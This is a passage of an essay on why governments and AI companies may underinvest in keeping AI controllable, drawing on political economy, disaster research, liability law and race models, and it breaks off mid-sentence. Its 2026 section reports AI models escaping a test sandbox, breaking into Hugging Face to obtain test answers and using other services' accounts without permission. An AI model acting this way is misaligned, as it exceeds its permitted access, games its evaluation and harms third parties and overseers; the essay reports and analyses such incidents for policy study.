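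Public institutions don't yet lengthen people's horizons on AI as they do on property. British courts have protected property continuously for more than 300 years, while the public bodies that test AI are only a few years old. Some have survived a change of government. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which a Conservative government founded in 2023, continued under Labour after the 2024 election and became the AI Security Institute. But a rule does little to lengthen anyone's horizon if the next president can cancel it with a signature, as Donald Trump did when he revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

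### Companies and the next quarter

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives at 401 American companies what they would do if they looked likely to miss a profit target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value.

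Another question was about a project with a 16% return at a company whose capital cost 12%, which made the project clearly worthwhile. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the project would leave profits exactly at analysts' forecast, and at 59% if it would push profits just below the forecast.

Only about one in ten of the people approached responded, and executives don't always do what they say they would in a hypothetical case. Still, people seldom exaggerate this kind of behaviour to make themselves look good.

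Company accounts show a similar pattern. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) used data on about 1,500 American companies from 1990 to 2018 to compare firms that just met analysts' profit forecasts with firms that just missed them. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the firms that just met the forecast, and their patenting also grew less over the next four years. Top executives at these firms earned 3.6% more and were less likely to leave the following year. Terry treats the gap in research spending as a sign that some firms cut research to meet the forecast, not as an effect of meeting it.

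Short-term targets seem to do modest damage overall. In Terry's model of the whole economy, they lower growth by 0.05 percentage points a year. They also raise the value of the average firm by about 1%, because they restrain managers who would otherwise overspend on research to gain prestige or run a bigger company. In AI, the expensive prestige project is usually a stronger model, so a company under pressure to show a profit might well cut its safety team, but it might also train its next model more slowly.

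Accounting rules make self-interested cuts to safety more likely than that symmetry suggests. American companies must subtract research costs from profit at once, but spread the cost of buildings and equipment over several years. Dismissing safety researchers therefore raises this year's profit far more, per dollar saved, than buying fewer chips. Terry finds no clear difference in equipment spending between firms that just met their forecasts and firms that just missed them.

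Founders and private owners might be more patient. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, so other shareholders cannot remove them over a bad quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic grew as private companies, with no analysts' forecasts to meet. Anthropic also gave the power to choose most of its board to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

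The survey gives little support to the idea that ownership makes a big difference. Executives of private firms were about as willing as those of public ones to cut research (86% against 80%) or delay a project (59% against 55%), though only 46 private firms took part. Companies whose insiders held more of the shares did not differ significantly from the rest. Executives of technology firms were significantly more willing to do both, with 90% saying they would cut research and 72% that they would delay a project. Private AI companies also need enormous sums from investors, who want to see progress before the next funding round, and they face pressure from rival firms. A founder without voting control can also have a very insecure position. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

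Shareholders have one advantage over dictators because they can sell their stake when they leave. Someone who plans to sell his shares next year still cares about profits in 2050 if the buyer does, because the buyer will pay less for a company with a bad future. But the share price restrains a company only if buyers notice the risk and expect the company itself to bear the loss.

### A loss 3, 10 or 30 years away

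If a decision-maker's chance of losing his post is h each year, his chance of still holding it after n years is (1 − h)^n. If he cares about a failure of control only when it happens while he is in post, his discount for delay, b, is also (1 − h)^n.

The table's rates of 5% a year for a monarch and 18% for a military ruler come from figures that Geddes and colleagues report. An average stay of seven years in office implies a rate of about 14% for a typical autocrat. The rate for chief executives and finance chiefs in Terry's sample is 12.3%. None of these works includes a comparable rate for elected leaders, so the table's 20% for them is an assumption, equivalent to an average of five years in office.

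| Decision-maker | Yearly chance of leaving | In post after 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| Company executive | 12.3% | 67% | 27% | 2% |
| Average autocrat | 14% | 64% | 22% | 1% |
| Military ruler | 18% | 55% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Elected leader | 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |

The average autocrat looks no further ahead than a company executive. Only monarchs, and other autocrats who have become as secure as monarchs, look further ahead.

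With these chances and the same stakes and perceptions as in the earlier example, the model gives the risk that each of them would leave in place. All of them start from a risk of 10%.

| Decision-maker | Loss in 3 years | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 0.23% | 0.33% | 0.9% |
| Average autocrat | 0.31% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Elected leader | 2% | 9.3% | 10% |
| AI company | 3.7% | 9.3% | 10% |

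Only the monarch spends anything on a danger 30 years away. The average autocrat has a lot at stake, but he spends nothing because he is almost certain that the loss will fall on somebody else.

The constant yearly rates are crude. They understate how long a dictator who has survived his dangerous early years is likely to last, and they leave out his natural death. They probably make companies look more farsighted than they are, because an executive who expects to keep his job for years may still think mainly about the end of the quarter. AI could also change the rates. If better surveillance cut the average autocrat's yearly risk of losing power from 14% to 5%, his chance of still ruling in ten years would rise from 22% to 60%. He would then have more reason to keep AI controllable, but only after he had come to depend on it.

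Leaving office doesn't protect a leader from human extinction, so an elected leader's selfish horizon for that risk is his life expectancy, not his term. If extinction is 10 or 30 years away, a dictator is more likely than an elected leader to die before it happens, so elected leaders may well have the longer selfish horizon.

### If dangerous AI is only a few years away

Three years seems a much more natural assumption than thirty. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could succeed half the time at software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, in the autumn of 2028. The trend may not last, and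 a model that can do a year of programming may not be able to escape human control. But a leader who takes the trend seriously has to consider what could happen during his present term.

Differences in time horizon matter little when the danger is only three years away. The monarch is about 170 times as likely as the elected leader to still be in office after 30 years, but only 1.7 times as likely after three. Over three years, the fivefold difference in assumed stakes matters more than the difference in horizons, and a fairly ordinary mistake about the risk can too. A monarch who put the risk at less than 60% of its true level would lose the whole benefit of his longer horizon.

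For leaders with fixed terms, the date their term ends can matter more than the average time leaders spend in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he would still be president during an AI disaster in late 2028, but his successor would have to deal with one in 2030.

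## How elections reward or neglect protection against disaster

An elected leader who mishandles a disaster usually risks only his job. That may still give him a stronger reason to protect people than a dictator has, because a dictator can let a great many people die and stay in power. This argument comes from selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

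### Why some leaders buy public goods

The theory describes a political system by the sizes of two groups. The ruling coalition (W) is the group of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. The selectorate (S) is everyone from whom he could draw those supporters, which means nearly all adult citizens in a democracy and senior officers in a junta.

To keep these people, he has to make them better off than a rival would. He can give them private goods, such as cash, contracts and jobs, or he can provide public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone. Suppose he has $100 million to spend. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $100,000, but if he needs 10 million, he can give each only $10. If the same money would buy a flood defence worth $50 to each person, the first leader does better by handing out cash and the second by building the defence. In general, a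 public good that costs C and is worth v to each supporter is the better purchase when

W·v > C

In this example the balance tips at two million supporters. Neither leader has to care about anyone's welfare.

A small coalition also makes it easier for a bad leader to survive. A rival can promise the leader's supporters more, but they know that the rival may replace them once he is in power. If he chose his coalition at random, a defector's chance of a place in it would be W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the group it is drawn from. With 1,000 essential supporters drawn from a million party members, that chance is one in a thousand, so most supporters would rather stay loyal to the leader.

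Controllable AI looks like a public good. Testing that stops a dangerous system from escaping protects people whether or not they paid for it or support the government. The theory therefore predicts that democracies will supply more of it than autocracies, but still too little, because controllable AI also protects foreigners, who are not part of the government's coalition.

The prediction is weaker if loss of control threatens the ruling coalition itself. A member of a dictator's inner circle who expected to lose his position, and perhaps his life, to runaway AI would surely value protection at more than $100,000, and a thousand such people are enough to justify spending the $100 million. Evidence on tsunamis supports this. Quiroz Flores (2018), in *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, found that countries with large coalitions generally protect people better, but that every type of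 regime, including single-party ones, installs more sea-level monitoring stations when its own capital is near the coast. Selectorate theory therefore implies that autocrats have a reason to prevent AI from displacing them, but much less reason to prevent accidents that would mostly hurt other people.

### Who dies in natural disasters, and who loses office

Governments can't prevent earthquakes, but they can enforce building codes and train rescuers, so death tolls give some idea of how hard they try to protect people. In a 2005 article that started much of the research on this subject, Matthew Kahn compared disaster deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had about as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with good institutions also had fewer deaths.

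Most later work agrees. Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, reviews dozens of studies and concludes that democracy and good government reduce the harm from disasters, while corruption increases it. Some studies of floods and hurricanes, however, found no clear effect of institutions. Tol gives the example of the Netherlands, which began its dike-building programme shortly after a new constitution created a strong central government that answered to a broad share of the population.

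The usual source of data, EM-DAT, records only disasters that did substantial harm, so a storm that a well-prepared country survived without trouble doesn't appear in it. Studies that use it probably miss some of the best prevention. This matters for the comparison with AI control, which is mainly meant to prevent disasters. Using other data as well, Tol finds that lowering the chance of being harmed matters more than limiting the harm.

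The deaths alone don't show that elections are the reason. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, tested this by checking whether leaders were more likely to lose office after disasters. They scored the size of each country's coalition from 0 to 1, with Western European democracies at 1, Saudi Arabia at 0.25 and Pakistan after its 1999 coup at 0. They followed 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004, allowing for age, income, population and economic growth.

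In the most democratic countries, five disasters in a year with no deaths lowered a leader's risk of removal by about 7%, perhaps because they gave him a chance to look competent. If 10,000 people died, his risk nearly doubled. In the most autocratic countries, five disasters raised the risk by about 20%, and deaths made almost no difference.

Autocrats seem to fear disasters because disasters bring angry people together and weaken the state's ability to repress them. When Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the junta did not try to evacuate people, and within a week soldiers were forcing survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries. An AI failure that froze bank accounts and sent depositors into the streets might worry an autocrat more than a failure that killed a larger number of hospital patients without drawing much attention.

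Wealth doesn't seem to prevent many disaster deaths where a ruler needs only a small coalition to stay in power. In Quiroz Flores and Smith's main estimates, doubling income per head is associated with about 12% fewer disaster deaths in the most democratic countries and no fewer in the most autocratic ones. A rich autocracy can afford AI safety research, but these estimates give little reason to expect it to fund any unless the ruler himself feels threatened.

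The evidence has weaknesses. The link between coalition size and deaths comes mostly from comparing different countries, and it is less clear when each country is compared with itself over time. Quiroz Flores and Smith think this is because institutions change too rarely. Critics have also said that the coalition score is hard to distinguish from ordinary measures of democracy, although using one of those instead gives similar results. Finally, death tolls of 10,000 occur in only about one in 500 democratic country-years.

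The punishment also grows much more slowly than the death toll. By the same estimates, 100 deaths raise a democratic leader's risk of removal by about 39%, and 10,000 deaths raise it by about 94%. The slow growth partly reflects the logarithmic form of the equation, and nobody can check whether it holds for catastrophes as large as those AI might cause. But a leader can lose an election only once, so at some point extra deaths must stop adding to the punishment.

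### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

If voters punish deaths, politicians should want to prevent them. The main evidence against this comes from the United States, where Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county and removed national swings, so the results don't simply reflect that some places are more exposed to hurricanes or more loyal to one party.

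Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain in votes, yet each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Those are averages, and the next project would probably save less than the best ones did. Even so, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

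Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded money paid directly to individuals but gave no clear reward for relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. They found little support for the idea that voters ignore preparedness because they have short memories or credit the wrong president. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when one administration started and finished them.

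These voters rewarded private goods, which seems to conflict with selectorate theory's central claim that leaders with large coalitions win support through public goods. Both sets of findings can still be right. Voters may punish a government that lets thousands of people die, even if they would not have noticed the levee that would have saved them. In that case, a politician has a reason to prevent disasters that seem likely before the next election, but very little reason to prevent others.

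Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spent on it, even at the expense of other programmes, and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Many brought up prevention before the interviewers did. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures, and those votes are harder to explain as people trying to sound responsible.

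The most likely way to reconcile this with the election results is that voters know less about prevention in a normal election. A survey or ballot paper tells people what the government proposes to do, but in a normal election few voters know what was spent on flood control. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have no reason to advertise their prevention work, so voters don't hear about it and don't give them credit for it.

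### A danger that has never happened

AI control is even harder for voters to see than a levee. They can look at a levee, and they have watched floods on television, but nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control over AI. If a laboratory's precautions prevent one, the public will notice nothing, and even experts may not know whether the precautions were needed.

An elected leader can expect almost no credit for preventing a disaster, so his electoral incentive to prevent one comes almost entirely from fear of being blamed if it happens. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a serious AI accident during his term, and that such an accident would raise his chance of defeat from 50% to 90%. Halving the chance of an accident would then raise his chance of re-election by 0.8 percentage points. If the necessary rules slowed the economy or annoyed donors enough to lower his chance of re-election by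 one point, he would be more likely to win without them, however much good they did.

Elections give politicians the strongest incentive to prevent accidents that are big enough to make the news but leave the political system intact. They give no incentive to prevent the worst outcomes, because if AI took power from people or killed them all, there would be no later election in which voters could punish politicians. Elections are therefore most likely to encourage precautions against the worst outcomes when those precautions also prevent smaller accidents.

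A smaller disaster could change this by making the danger familiar. Experts had called the flood defences of California's Central Valley a time bomb, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The next year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, and the measure won majorities even in counties that would get little direct benefit. In New Orleans, though, the concern soon faded. Healy and Malhotra report that 30% of residents put levees and flood protection among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but only 2% named it as their top concern in mid-2008. The questions differed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

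The airport security introduced after the September 11 attacks has lasted, probably because every passenger sees it. A government that wanted credit for controlling AI might likewise do well to choose measures that people notice, such as a public licence for powerful models. These may not be the measures that reduce the risk most.

### What voters want done about AI

Most Americans already say they want AI kept under control. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a poll of 2,000 adults published that October by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for limits on such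 AI, so its choice of question may have skewed the result, but the result is consistent with Gallup's.

This is much closer to the public that Gilens and colleagues describe than to one that cares only about relief after a disaster. It doesn't show how many people would change their vote over AI. A voter who wants strict rules on AI may care more about rents or immigration, and a party that knows this can ignore his views on AI without losing his vote.

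Companies that would have to pay for AI rules are less likely than voters to lose interest in them. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger safeguards.

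Political scientists disagree about how much this kind of money distorts policy. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that, controlling for the views of the affluent and of organised interests, the views of average Americans had almost no effect on what the government did. But Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien showed in 2017 that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of these questions, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. The middle class therefore often got the policies it wanted, though perhaps only because the rich wanted them too.

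Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, and found that the side with more money did not reliably win and that the existing policy usually survived. Where few AI rules exist, this favors a company that opposes them, because it only needs to prevent change, and AI can advance a lot during even a few years' delay. Lobbyists can also lose badly when they ask for change. Large technology companies wanted a ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

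### If leaders need fewer people

Selectorate theory treats the size of the coalition as fixed by a country's institutions, but advanced AI could shrink it. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that elites extended the vote partly because they needed ordinary people as soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers. Many European countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of major wars. If machines can do the fighting and most of the work, rulers lose that reason to share power.

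In the flood-defence example, a leader whose essential supporters fell from ten million to one million would switch from building the defence to handing out cash. Elections could prevent this as long as governments had to obey the results. But a government that could fund itself by taxing automated companies and defend itself with an automated army would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

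## Competition and limited liability in AI companies

American AI companies still largely decide for themselves how much to spend on keeping AI controllable. They have two commercial reasons to spend too little. A company can't lose more than it owns, however much harm it does, and one that slows down to be careful may lose its customers to a rival.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if a court could order it to pay more than it has. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives him no reason to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that he therefore takes too little care and also takes up dangerous activities that he should leave alone. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions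 of dollars of damage.

Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion is developing a system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $500 million to society as a whole but only $50 million to the company, so the company would refuse to pay $200 million for it.

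The model of spending on control can estimate how much limited liability reduces a company's spending. In this example, each unit of control costs $20 million and removes 39% of the remaining risk (k = 0.5), and the company sees the risk correctly and doesn't discount the future. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would spend $129 million and leave a risk of 1 in 25,000. Because it can lose only a tenth of the cost of the harm, it spends $37 million and leaves a risk of 1 in 2,500.

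These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence because a company can avoid liability by taking reasonable care. If courts set reasonable care at $129 million of spending, a company worth more than about $370 billion would find it cheaper to comply. The $100 billion company would not, because its low spending and expected liability together come to only $77 million. However, Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money. When care costs money, MacMinn (2002) finds in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that strict liability produces more care than negligence.

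Some AI companies are valuable enough to lose a trillion dollars. Alphabet was worth more than $3 trillion in late 2025, and investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Victims of a catastrophe would probably recover much less than these sums, because an AI company's value comes largely from expected future profits, which the catastrophe would wipe out. Shareholders would still lose the full amount, and that potential loss gives the company a reason to be careful.

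Like a company with limited liability, a dictator can lose only so much in a disaster. If the disaster would already take his power and his life, he has no further selfish reason to care how many people it kills.

### How companies behaved when they gained protection

A Supreme Court case made it possible to test part of Shavell's theory. A parent company doesn't normally have to pay its subsidiaries' debts, because they are legally separate companies. Some federal appeals courts had made an exception for toxic waste. They held a parent responsible for cleaning up a bankrupt subsidiary's site if the parent had been able to control the subsidiary. In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the site itself.

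Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the regions where parent companies gained protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. The comparison covered almost 7,000 parent companies and controlled for differences between parents and between chemicals. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They didn't produce more or employ more people, but they did 15% to 17% less to prevent pollution in the production process, for example by modifying equipment.

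The increase came mostly from subsidiaries that were closer to insolvency, as the theory predicts, since a parent only needs protection from bills that its subsidiary can't pay. It was also larger where executives' pay rewarded them for volatile share prices. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) studies the opposite case, a 2008 ruling that exposed the creditors of some companies to cleanup costs, and finds that companies near bankruptcy then polluted less.

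An increase of 5% to 9% is much smaller than the tenfold error in the trillion-dollar example. But most of the subsidiaries could pay for their own cleanups, and all of them still had to follow other environmental rules. AI companies face fewer such rules. Alphabet would also have less of its wealth at risk if it put its riskiest AI work into a thinly funded subsidiary.

### The race to build it first

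*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

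A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill affects who wins the race, and when it is low, a team can win by skimping on safety.

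Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s·e. But it also adds d to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

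With five teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. With only two teams, both choose complete safety.

Knowledge changes this. A team that knows its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake. It ends up with a safety equal to its lead divided by e (or 1, if that is lower). A team with a large lead can therefore be careful, but with full enmity a team that is only 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster. These are the risks that the formulas give when μ = 2:

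| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can make the race less dangerous when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

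AI companies are closest to the last column because they publish their test scores and can try each other's products on release day. The model fits them badly in other ways. It has one race with one winner, while AI companies have shared the market for years, and it has no government that could set a minimum level of safety.

Limited liability can also increase enmity (e) in the model's sense. If losing the race would bankrupt a company, its shareholders lose everything whether a rival succeeds or their own AI causes a disaster, so their e is close to 1. Their position is much like that of a doomed ruler who gambles on a war. Shareholders who also own part of the rival company have a lower e. Governments may have a higher e, since a dictator who expected a hostile power to use AI to overthrow him might prefer a disaster to that power's success. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity of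 that kind.

Companies could escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of an antitrust case may deter AI companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might also prevent a coordinated pause.

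### Customers, reputation and the executives' own lives

Commercial pressure also favours control, up to a point, because hardly anyone would pay for an AI agent that ignored instructions or deleted the wrong files. But an agent that does what its customer asks can still harm other people, and the customer may have little reason to complain. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), an Australian asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class.

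Accidents can also ruin a company's reputation. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the accident. Cruise's chief executive resigned within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

How much reputation a company loses seems to depend on whom it harms. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found in 2008 that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. Yet Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly had earlier found that companies that broke environmental laws lost little beyond the legal penalties. Investors stop trusting a company that has lied to them, but people who live near a polluting factory may never have been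 its customers. An AI company should likewise expect to lose more reputation from an accident that hurts its users than from one that hurts other people.

Limited liability does not protect executives from an AI that could kill everyone, so they have a personal reason to reduce that risk. However, a chief executive whose company is careful is still exposed to rivals' mistakes, as a careful autocrat would be. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the total risk is 9.6%. It falls to 8.7% if one company halves its own risk, and to 4.9% if all five do. An executive who wants to live therefore has a much stronger reason to support a joint slowdown than to slow down alone.

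Some executives also hope that AI will save their lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. An American man of 55 has roughly a 1% chance of dying in a given year, so a two-year delay gives him about a 2% chance of missing the cures. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than two percentage points, he should want it for selfish reasons alone.

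In a lesser disaster, an executive would probably lose his job and much of the value of his shares, but keep his house. History suggests that this kind of protection encourages risk-taking. In the nineteenth century, new laws in New England protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so bankers who married afterwards had less of their household's wealth at risk. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found in 2021 that the banks these men managed borrowed more, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s, than banks managed by men who had married earlier.

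### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, including a prototype it never meant to release, and had weakened their safeguards to see their full ability. The models escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They also used accounts on four other services without permission.

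Hugging Face's own security team stopped the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI deactivated the prototype afterwards, so the incident fell short of loss of control. But *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible.

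The judgment-proof problem doesn't explain the accident, since OpenAI could easily afford to compensate Hugging Face. Part of the explanation may be that stricter isolation would have slowed OpenAI's research while mainly protecting other people. When OpenAI tightened its controls after the break-in, it said that doing so slowed its research. OpenAI wasn't unusually careless. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), notes that Anthropic's models also got into the systems of three organisations during security tests.

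Amodei's essay, published in September, treats the break-in as a warning to the whole industry. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is more than many companies could pay for. His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did.
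- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, although Beijing's first response was hostile, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

This is roughly what one would expect a company in a race to offer. Anthropic can let evaluators in without falling far behind, but it might lose its position if it slowed down alone. Executives at other companies seem to see the problem the same way. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

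Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, is more cynical and points out that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be a good sales pitch. A joint slowdown would save the companies money as well as reduce the danger, so it is hard to tell which motive matters more. But if both motives favor a slowdown, that would be good for safety, because the companies would be more likely to keep to the agreement.

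Citing more than two dozen sources who spoke to Axios in November, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profits first. Anthropic also faces pressure over quarterly results now that it has gone public. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October on grounds that they dispute, which may discourage others from speaking up.

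The sources are anonymous, but neither company's reply contradicts them. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. If a company does keep its best model off the market, that is better evidence of caution than publishing an essay, because the company gives up revenue.

But withholding a model from release removes only some of the danger. The prototype that helped break into Hugging Face was for internal use only. A company can still use such models to speed up its research, but customers and reviewers never see them, so the commercial pressure to make them controllable is weak.

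### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, when a small accident shows that an AI system might have caused a catastrophe. Companies would then pay in advance for the risk of accidents too large for them to compensate afterward.

In the trillion-dollar example, the company can't pay for $900 billion of the harm. If the harm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the company ignores $900 million of expected harm. If it also has a 10% chance of a revealing near miss, a $9 billion penalty for the near miss would offset that. If the chance of a near miss is only 1%, the penalty has to be $90 billion, nearly everything the company has. If near misses are rarer still, the company can't pay a large enough penalty.

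Courts would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Hugging Face's losses were modest, so a jury would need to decide how much worse the same failure might have been, and experts disagree enormously about that. American law also restricts punitive damages. They normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. But in 1993 it had upheld an award of 526 times the loss, partly because the potential harm was much larger, so Weil's proposal isn't hopeless. Congress or a state legislature could also make it easier.

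The most serious practical objection to heavy penalties is that they would encourage companies to hide near misses. OpenAI found the intrusions into the four other services while reviewing its own records, and it might have looked less carefully if each discovery could cost it billions. Larger penalties for concealment and a legal duty to report would help. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover incident reporting.

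### Strict liability

Porcaro would treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which remains dangerous however careful people are. American courts apply strict liability to such activities, so a jury wouldn't need to decide which precautions against a rogue AI are reasonable. Courts have traditionally reserved this rule for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, as Porcaro concedes, and data theft involves neither. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current law, courts that thought AI was socially useful were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies.

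Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last effect is plausible because a company that is liable for whatever customers do with its model may prefer to do the work itself. Strict liability also doesn't solve Shavell's problem, since a company still can't pay more than it has.

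Victims can already sue for negligence, but they have to show what the company did wrong. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan suggests that if a model behaves much as a criminal would, the case should go to a jury even without further evidence of carelessness.

Computer-crime law may not apply when an AI model acts without human direction. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a person who did what OpenAI's models did would probably have broken the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but nobody directed the models to do it. The firm also sees a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990. More than a dozen state attorneys general have still asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident.

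Congress had several proposals before it in the autumn of 2026:

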